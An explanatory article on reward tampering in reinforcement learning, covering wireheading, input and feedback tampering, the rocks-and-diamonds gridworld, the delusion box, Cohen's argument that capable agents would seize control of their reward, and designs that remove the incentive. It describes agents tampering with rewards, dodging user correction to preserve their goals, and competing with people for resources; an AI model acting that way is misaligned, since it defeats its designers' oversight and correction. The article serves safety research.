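# Reward tampering and the specification of goals for highly capable agents

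## What is reward tampering, and how does it differ from other failures of a goal?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act in ways that maximise a number called the reward. A chess program might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a factory robot might receive a point for every part it fits correctly. Designers like this method when they can recognise success more easily than they can spell out how to reach it, because the agent finds the behaviour itself. But such an agent has as much reason to increase its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task as it has to do the task.

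In this setting, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a system that picks posts for a news feed. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given the state. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A standard reward-maximising agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the whole run.

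Most of the assumptions behind an MDP are mild. The state can be as small as the positions of the dirt in a house that a robot must vacuum, or as large as the physical state of the universe. A stronger assumption is that the designers can assign rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues drop that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first circulated in 2019) and work with more than one reward at a time.

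The intended reward is what the designers would give if they saw the true state of the world and judged it as they meant to. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The implemented reward function is the program or learned model that computes this number. Let $\Theta$ stand for the settings that determine a particular reward function. At time $t$ the agent observes $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, while the designers intended $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. The two expressions differ only in their settings, and $\Theta_t$ has a time index because it can change while the agent is running.

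A cleaning robot's owner wants clean floors. The robot's program counts the dirty patches in a camera image, subtracts the count from a fixed score, and sends the result to the part of the robot that plans its route. The camera, the program and any person whose ratings adjust the program make up the reward process, which is everything that turns the state of the world into the number the agent receives. Each part is a physical thing in the robot's world, so the robot's actions may affect it.

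### Two kinds of tampering

In reward function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function, or the feedback that trains or updates it. A robot that asks its owner which rooms matter most also influences its future reward function, but the owner welcomes this influence and it isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers when it causes any of the conditions to fail under which the designers expect the implemented function to eventually match the intended one. These conditions typically include that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback.

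Their hypothetical example is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out that it can write its own update, installing a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. They label another example partly real. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. Their fully real example is the rats described below.

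Designers often cannot write a good reward function by hand, so they train one on human judgements instead. This makes feedback tampering possible, a form of reward function tampering that works through the people or the data from which the reward is learned. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more "likes". Everitt and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, but if it is true, and if the algorithms' task was to serve useful content, they count it as a case in which ordinary commercial systems already tamper with their reward process.

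Input tampering leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it false information about the world. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead placed itself between the camera and the object in a way that tricked the reward model, the function that had learned to score its attempts.

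Here too, the definition depends on which changes are permissible. A robot is allowed to change what its camera shows by turning its head. It tampers when it pushes the relation between the task and its observations outside the range the designers intended, for example by holding a picture in front of the lens. That relation is harder to inspect than a reward function. An engineer can run a reward function on any input, but to check what a camera would report in some state of the world, she has to create that state or simulate it well.

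### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

An older name for much of this is wireheading. The term comes from Larry Niven's science fiction stories, which from 1969 on featured "wireheads" who stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains through an implant. Niven drew on real experiments that began with Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

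Olds made the discovery by accident when he was new to McGill University and an electrode he had implanted in a rat's brain missed its target (Thompson, 1999, *James Olds*, a biographical memoir). When he gave the rat brief shocks with a hand-held button, it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one. When a rat could switch on the current itself with a lever, it did so about once every five seconds. In another test, Olds withheld food from a rat for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the current available halfway down the right one. The rat learned to run to that halfway point, where it stopped and never went on to the food.

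The rats forgot to eat and sleep with some electrode placements but not others, a distinction missing from the usual version of the story, which Everitt and colleagues repeat. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that animals with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as their bodies could stand it; one pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. An animal with its electrode in the septal area, the region named in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had one hour a day, but still only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the whole day. It is also not settled whether the current felt good. Early researchers assumed that it produced pleasure, but the review *Seeking motivation and reward* describes later observations, such as sniffing and increased exploration, that led to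 an account in terms of seeking.

A more important gap in the analogy with artificial agents is that the experimenters created the rats' direct route to the signal, by opening the skull, placing the wire and building the lever. The rats' behavior is good evidence that a learner will take such a route once somebody has provided it, bypassing what the signal normally stands for, but it is no evidence that a learner will find one by itself.

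Writers on AI have adopted the word "wireheading", some for reward tampering in general and others only for direct control of the signal, by rewriting the reward program or its output. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a forerunner of the later paper, grew out of an attempt to sort the different types of wireheading, for which Everitt and Hutter credit the philosopher Toby Ord. That attempt led to the separate names for function tampering and input tampering.

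### Gaming and misspecification

Reward tampering is one kind of reward hacking, the umbrella term for obtaining unintended reward by any means. Another kind is reward gaming, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function without altering it. In the best-known example of reward hacking, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This was gaming because the scoring program was intact and had accurate information about the power-ups the boat collected, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

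Misspecification is the flaw itself, the mismatch between the reward that the designers wrote and the one they meant. Skalse and colleagues give a small example with a cleaning robot and three rooms. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so the true reward is 1 for each, but the robot's reward function counts only the attic. By that function, cleaning the attic alone (score 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (score 0). By the true reward it is worse, 1 against 2. They call a pair of reward functions hackable whenever two policies exist that the functions rank in opposite order like this. In symbols, with $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the expected total reward under each function, the pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

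$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Leaving something out is not always harmful. If the function counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists, because cleaning one room never scores higher than cleaning two.

DeepMind's post *Specification gaming* (2020) attributes gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, which suggests that a better reward function would fix it. Tampering needs a different solution. A reply in the discussion under the post argues that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would have to run somewhere, and someone would still have to make sure that the agent did not tamper with it there.

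In input tampering, the reward function stays intact, as in gaming, but the agent interferes with the reward process, as in tampering. Everitt and colleagues accept both descriptions and class it as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward function by manipulating its inputs.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test each agent design they discuss in a gridworld, a toy environment of square cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. In the basic version, the reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in a marked goal area minus the number of rocks there.

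The version for reward function tampering adds two settings that the agent can change, $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$. The observed reward becomes

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each setting has its own tile on the grid, and the setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on that tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, both settings change to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The settings start out reversed, so the implemented function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The designers rely on the agent not to avoid the user's tile and to stay off the setting tiles. If both conditions hold, the user corrects the mistake and the agent gathers diamonds.

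Suppose that the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, as in the published drawing. Simple arithmetic then gives the reward per time step once everything is in place:

| What the agent does | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Goal area holds | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, brings the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user, brings the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
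| Flips the diamond setting, brings everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

An optimal standard agent does what the last row describes, setting both parameters to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds. The agent in the middle row also tampers, although it never changes a setting. It prevents a correction by avoiding the user, which is feedback tampering. Neither agent has misunderstood anything, and a better planner or a better model of the grid would only lead the agent to the last row's behavior sooner.

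A trained agent did much the same in a related grid. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter used an idea from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words on the board set the rules and the player can push them around. The reward function at first correctly rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard reinforcement learner quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks counted, and then collected rocks. It earned more reward than an agent that did not tamper but collected far fewer diamonds, so someone who watched only the reward would have picked the wrong agent.

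The grid also exposes a difficulty in the definition, because nothing in the mathematics marks the setting tiles as special. One can include the two settings in the state and describe the whole thing as an ordinary MDP with a single, fixed reward function that gives more reward after the agent has stepped on certain tiles. Under that description, the agent is gaming a badly chosen reward function, not tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that one cannot identify reward function tampering in a standard MDP. Someone first has to declare which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the agent is supposed to respect.

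Skalse and colleagues go further and call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". They argue that if the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle forbid every form of it, so a failure to forbid it is one more misspecification. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it is of limited use to a designer because, as Everitt and colleagues observe, the original reward function can no longer penalise anything once a new one has replaced it. The interpretation also matters more outside a toy grid, where the parts of the environment are not labelled. For example, whether a news-feed user's mood belongs to the world the algorithm is meant to act on or to the process that scores the algorithm depends on what the designers wanted.

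### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which designs give an agent reason to tamper. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond nodes for the utilities whose sum it maximises, and round nodes for chance events, which cover everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

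An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn leads to more of what the agent optimises. In the diagram this becomes a matter of tracing paths. Influencing some variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a chain of arrows that runs from a decision to a utility. In the grid with changeable settings, two of the routes from the first action $A_1$ to the reward $R_2$ are

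$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The first path runs through the state: the agent moves objects and the reward goes up, as the designers intended. The second path runs through the settings of the reward function, so tampering with them is a possible instrumental goal.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved the rule for diagrams with a single decision and applied it to a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect the clicks, so the later opinions lie on a path from decision to utility and the system may have reason to shift them. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts. Because the system cannot change them, doing so cannot be an instrumental goal, even though it would be useful.

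A variable may affect the utility only through the agent's own later actions, as with a gauge that affects nothing except what the agent decides after reading it. The agent may still have reason to influence such a variable, but only to make it more informative about something else. A robot that wipes its camera lens is a harmless example.

These rules can show that an incentive is absent, because without a path no choice of probabilities for the diagram can produce it. If a path exists, the theorem guarantees only that some choice of probabilities would produce the incentive. An arrow means that one variable *can* depend on another, not that it does. For example, if the implemented reward function already returns the maximum in every state, the agent cannot gain by changing the settings, even though the path through $\Theta_2$ is still in the diagram. A diagram therefore also cannot measure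 how strong an incentive is. Showing that an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper requires specific numbers, like those in the table above.

The negative verdict means only that an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function as a means to its utility. The agent can still alter the function as a side effect of something else. The verdict also depends on the diagram's arrows being right. Someone who modelled that Super Mario game without knowing about the bug would draw no arrow from the player's moves to the code that keeps the score. The diagram would then wrongly rule out tampering, since the right sequence of moves would still rewrite the score.

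## Why would a more capable agent tamper with its reward?

Whether an agent gains by tampering depends on how much reward tampering brings, what the agent must give up to do it, and whether it can find a way. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that most reinforcement learning agents could not yet tamper seriously. They expected the problem to grow as agents became better at planning and at predicting the results of their actions in unfamiliar situations. They saw nothing in principle to prevent serious tampering, because an advanced system designed to maximise reward could recognise the same exploits that people can. Other researchers have tried to establish the stronger claim that tampering is the best available policy for a capable enough agent.

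### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful as a limiting case because nothing it does can be explained by a lack of intelligence. According to the encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

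Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that sits between this environment and the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box. The box runs that program on the inner environment's output and passes the result to the agent. At first the box changes nothing. The agent does not initially know the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think one likely.

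They compared four agents that differ in what they maximise:

- The reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward that arrives as part of its input. It programs the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and gets more the sooner this happens. It programs the box to show those observations.
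- The prediction-seeking agent gets utility whenever it predicts its next input correctly. It programs the box to produce a sequence that it can predict without error.
- The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility by ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It does not keep using the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from inputs that it did not expect. Since it wrote the box's program, it can learn little from the output beyond the fact that the box exists. The inner environment is more complex, and observing it could rule out many more hypotheses, but the agent cannot do so while the box is overwriting its inputs. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Their argument covers an idealised version that plans with full knowledge of its true environment, and they only expect a learning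 version to behave similarly. In practice, designers usually want something other than knowledge, such as a clean floor, and this agent has no reason to clean a floor unless it would learn something by doing so.

How sure must the reinforcement learning agent be that the box exists before it tries to use it? Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box is worth at least $P$ per step, counting nothing for the case where there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, counting the full reward of 1 for that case. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

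$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.7, the agent needs to be 77% sure before it tampers. If the average is 0.2, 56% is enough. Every doubtful assumption in the calculation favours honest work, so the agent may start tampering earlier. The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the real task takes ten steps and faking the result with the box takes three, a probability of $2^{-7}$, less than 1%, is enough.

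Ring and Orseau give two reasons to think that an agent that has taken over its reward could still endanger others, unlike the rats at their levers. First, their reinforcement learning agent overwrites only the reward and still receives the rest of its input, so it can go on reasoning and acting. Second, the environment may also be able to change the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that receives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that can always get a reward of 1 from the box loses reward only if its code changes, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole purpose is to survive.

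### When tampering is always the better action

Ring and Orseau offer most of their results as informal arguments. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a short lemma that makes the conditions explicit. In their model the reward depends on what the agent observes and not directly on the state of the world. A task-focused action changes the observation only by changing the world. A tampering action can change the observation directly. They assume that

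1. the tampering action brings the maximum reward of 1 in every state,
2. no task-focused action brings more than $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, where $r_{\text{task}}$ is less than 1, and
3. the tampering action is available in every state.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, so future rewards count for less than present ones. Under the three assumptions, the optimal agent tampers in every state, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

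Suppose that honest work earns at most 0.7 per step and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. The agent can tamper forever, work honestly for one step and then tamper forever, or always work honestly:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10, \qquad 0.7 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.7, \qquad \frac{0.7}{1-0.9} = 7.$$

A single honest step earns the agent 0.3 less immediate reward than tampering. This difference, $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, is the same for every discount factor, so even an agent that cared only about its next reward would tamper.

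Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward. Such a model earns more reward for a nonsensical answer it grades 1 than for a careful answer it honestly grades 0.7. The small models they trained this way did inflate their grades.

The proof is short because it assumes that tampering sacrifices no reward, always succeeds and is always available. These assumptions hold for a model that grades itself but not for most agents. If an agent must first spend $k$ steps preparing, with no reward during that time, then at a discount factor of 0.9 tampering is worth $0.9^k \times 10$. Honest work is worth 7, so tampering is better with three steps of preparation (7.29) but worse with four (6.56). At a discount factor of 0.99, honest work is worth 70, and tampering is still better even with 35 steps of preparation.

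Capability matters here because a more skilful agent needs fewer steps to prepare for tampering, and for an agent that plans further ahead, tampering can be worthwhile even if it takes more steps to prepare. The lemma also assumes that the agent would get less than the maximum reward by doing its job without tampering. If it can get a reward of 1 at every step that way, tampering brings it nothing extra in this model.

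### What does the reward stand for?

Neither of these models explains how an agent would come to treat its reward as a signal to control instead of as information about its task. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently capable agent would learn to do this. To set aside the difficulty of specifying a goal, they imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

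The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera records, which is closer to the agent's own computation. The two numbers have always agreed, so everything the agent has seen fits both hypotheses.

The agent can test these hypotheses by making the number the camera sees differ from the number on the box. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. This refutes the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent maximises the number the camera sees, which is input tampering.

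No observation can refute the proximal hypothesis, which holds that what matters is the reward signal the agent receives, not the state of the world the signal is meant to represent. Any evidence against it would reach the agent as another input, and the agent can always explain its past rewards by its inputs alone. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards were not real. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for this, such as a button, and the agent could then conclude that its reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He conceded that this makes the proximal hypothesis more complicated, and that with enough such complications the agent might never consider it. He thought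 this was worth researching.

Cohen sets out six assumptions in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the benefit exceeds the cost.
3. It does not consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
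5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will try to intervene in its reward. The other two are needed for the claim that this would be catastrophic, which Cohen and Hutter explain in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. However sure the agent is that its camera will keep recording a 1, it can use more energy to reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

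The claim about initial plausibility is the easiest to reject, at least for narrow tasks, and Cohen himself rejects it for chess programs. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated game, so the program would not test the alternative. But this exception does not extend to a system whose work already requires a detailed understanding of computers and cameras, because the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity for that system.

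The assumption that an agent loses little reward by testing is also open to dispute. A myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, would lose a large share of them to an experiment. Myopia helps only where tampering takes time, since in Africa and Ting's model even the most short-sighted agent tampers. Cohen has designed an agent to violate the assumption of rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

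Other critics deny that trained agents pursue reward, so they question whether an agent that understands where its reward comes from would aim at it. Cohen replies that an agent playing a long series of unfamiliar video games must use the score to work out what it should do, and must then try to raise the score. His argument is strongest for systems like this, which have to discover their goals while running, and weaker for a system that learned one fixed task in training.

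Cohen also doubts that less advanced agents would show the behaviour. If an agent tampers visibly before it can protect itself, people will turn it off, and it will lose its future reward. If this is right, good behaviour from a weaker agent is poor evidence about a stronger one. But the argument seems to apply only to tampering that people would notice and object to. An algorithm that slightly shifted its users' moods to collect more "likes" could continue for years without seizing control of anything.

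### When any reward may be corrupt

An agent could avoid Cohen's conclusion if it aimed at the intended reward and took the observed reward only as evidence of it. It would then have to decide which observed rewards to believe. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this problem with corrupt-reward Markov decision processes. These add a corruption function $C$ to an ordinary MDP, which converts the intended reward in each state into the observed one:

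$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The dot marks the intended reward and the hat marks the observed reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The function returns 1 in the shower, whatever the intended reward is, and returns the intended reward unchanged in an uncorrupted state. Corruption can come from tampering, a broken sensor, or a badly chosen reward function like the one in the boat race.

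They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it collects than the best policy for its environment. Worst-case regret is the largest shortfall across all the environments the agent might be in. Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where every reward function and every corruption function is possible. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\text{worst-case regret of } \pi \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{worst-case regret of the worst policy.}$$

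The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world. In the mirror world, each intended reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. If these rewards are accurate, the shower is the better choice. In the mirror world, the intended rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.4 for cakes. Over ten steps the results are:

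| What the robot does | Intended reward if observations are accurate | Intended reward in the mirror world | Larger regret of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in the shower | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Bakes cakes | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Five steps of each | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The two totals in each row add up to 10. By splitting its time, the robot halves its larger regret, and no policy can do better in this pair of worlds. Observation would not help the robot, because it would see the same rewards in either world.

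Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if any kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the intended one. They conclude that designers should state exactly what kinds of corruption they expect. They then add generous assumptions: the designers have made some states safe from corruption, only a limited number of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high intended reward.

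Even then, they prove that two idealised agents do almost as badly as possible in some sets of environments. One agent maximises observed reward, and the other maximises its best estimate of the intended reward. With ten states outside the safe area, the worst-case shortfall for both approaches 0.9 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. Each agent explores and then settles in the state that seems best to it, but that state may be the worst, and the state with the lowest observed reward may be the best. Only those two states need to be corrupt for this to happen.

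Both agents update their beliefs perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so greater intelligence would not help them. They lack information. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, it has no other evidence to correct the error. The proposed remedies are to give the agent evidence about a state from elsewhere, or to make it optimise less hard by choosing partly at random.

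The theorem rules out one reply to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out from its rewards what its designers meant. It is about learning and does not show that an agent will seek out corrupt rewards.

### Can designers lock the reward process away?

Designers could try to put the reward process out of the agent's reach. One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. Such measures can work without being perfect. Suppose that an attempt to tamper succeeds with probability $p$, and that people switch the agent off for good if it fails. Suppose also that the maximum reward is 1 per step, honest work earns 0.7 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expected discounted reward is then $10p$ for an attempt and 7 for honest work, so the agent does better by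 tampering only if $p$ is above 0.7. If honest work earned 0.95 per step, the agent would need a better than 95% chance of success. Designers can therefore deter tampering by strengthening the defences and by rewarding honest work at close to the maximum.

Cohen replies that he already assumes tampering is hard. "It would really have to take over the world," he says of his agent, and his argument concerns agents capable enough to do so. The probability $p$ that tampering succeeds depends on the agent's ability as well as on the defences, and an agent with a 99% chance of success would tamper at either level of reward for honest work. Designers might get little warning, because an agent with a 1% chance of success and an agent with a 60% chance both do honest work, so good behaviour does not reveal how much of the safety margin is left.

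Some parts of the reward process are also difficult to isolate. A person who judges the agent's work has to see the results, so the agent can influence her through the work itself. Protecting the reward in one place is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a laboratory where designers have made it virtually certain that no corruption occurs, but their negative result for the two idealised agents holds even when such safe states exist. In the standard setting, the rewards an agent receives in the laboratory are accurate there, but the agent can't use them to learn about the reward elsewhere.

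Defenders might use capable AI systems to guard the reward process. Cohen objects that if these guards also maximise reward, they have the same reason to tamper. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This objection would not apply to a guard that had nothing to gain from tampering. Cohen also thinks it would be unstable to give one agent the goal of thwarting another, because a small advantage for either, such as winning the trust of the humans involved, could decide the contest. An interviewer countered that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard.

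People can improve defences too, so defences won't necessarily fall behind. But people would have to keep improving them for as long as agents became more capable, and against methods that nobody had yet thought of. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for agent designs in which tampering is not an instrumental goal, so that a more capable agent would have no more reason to tamper, even though it would be better able to.

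## Can an agent be made to judge the future by the goal it has now?

An agent that can rewrite its reward function may still have no reason to do so, if it scores every possible future with the function it has when it decides. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program built on this idea. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. It may even change its utility function, provided it proves that the change is better according to the old one. A new function that gives every outcome the maximum score would normally fail this test, because a machine that adopted it would stop working towards its old goal, and the old function gives that outcome a low score.

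Everitt and colleagues call this principle current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, in a run that ends at time $m$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

while a current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The two sums differ in only one index. The first scores the state at time $t$ with the settings in force at time $t$, so the agent can raise the total by changing the settings. The second scores every future state with the present settings $\Theta_k$. The agent might get a higher total if $\Theta_k$ were different, but those settings were already in place when it chose its action, so no action it takes now can change them.

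In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the standard agent did best by flipping the diamond setting and bringing everything to the goal area. A current-reward-function agent scores the same plan with the reversed settings it has at the start, so the two rocks add 2 and the diamond subtracts 1, for a total of 1. Bringing only the rocks scores 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the setting.

This design requires the agent to be able to find out what the reward function would give in states it only imagines. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it normally receives a reward only for the state it is in. With this added ability, a model-based agent, which predicts the results of its plans, can score each prediction. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expected most model-based algorithms to be fairly easy to convert, but thought that model-free ones, which learn the value of actions directly from experience,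 might be harder.

Their own experiment nevertheless used a model-free version. It learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and maximised whichever the current reward description specified. This was the agent that did not tamper in the *Baba Is You* grid. It could still accidentally push the reward word while moving around, and would then start maximising rocks.

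### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can replace their own utility function or policy at any step. They overestimated this ability so that their safety result would also cover weaker agents. In their example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command instead of a move and set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

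What the agent does with the bug depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and on how it expects to act later:

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later actions to follow | Response to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Uses it |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | Leaves it alone |

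The hedonistic agent gets the maximum utility of 1 at every step after the rewrite, which no policy can beat. The ignorant agent does not anticipate that a rewrite will change its behaviour, so it values a plan the same with or without the rewrite and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its rewritten self would play worse chess, which its present utility function scores lower.

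The theorem for realistic agents states that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. But the same is true of the ignorant agent, since it never expects a gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict gain and show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

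They call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the same utility function that the agent maximises. Under the theorem, the agent therefore preserves its original goal, whether or not that goal was a good one. If the designers made a mistake, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent has reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

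The theorem also does not rule out input tampering. The chess agent could still alter the program that reports the state of the board so that it shows false wins.

### When the goal changes along the way

Users do change reward functions, and when they do, a current-reward-function agent changes its goal. In the grid, it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then clear the rocks away to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take it into account when they plan from agents that ignore it.

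An agent that considers time-inconsistency predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. This is the realistic agent under a newer name. A path in its causal influence diagram runs

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

where the first reward function still determines $R_3$. The agent cannot gain by changing how it scores the future, but it can gain by making sure that its later self keeps working for the present function. It therefore has an instrumental goal to preserve that function. Omohundro's argument of 2008 that intelligent systems will protect their goals assumes an agent of this kind.

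An agent that ignores time-inconsistency plans each action as if it would follow its present reward function to the end. It does not account for the possibility that its reward function will be corrected and it will then act differently, so its plan will often turn out wrong. In the diagram of its planning problem, no path leads from its future reward function, $\Theta_2$, to any reward, so the agent has no reason to protect or change that function.

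In the published drawing of the grid, the user's tile is just below the agent's starting point, on the direct path to the rocks. The agent that considers time-inconsistency walks around the user, stays off the setting tiles and gathers rocks. It walks around the user to protect its reward function, which is still feedback tampering.

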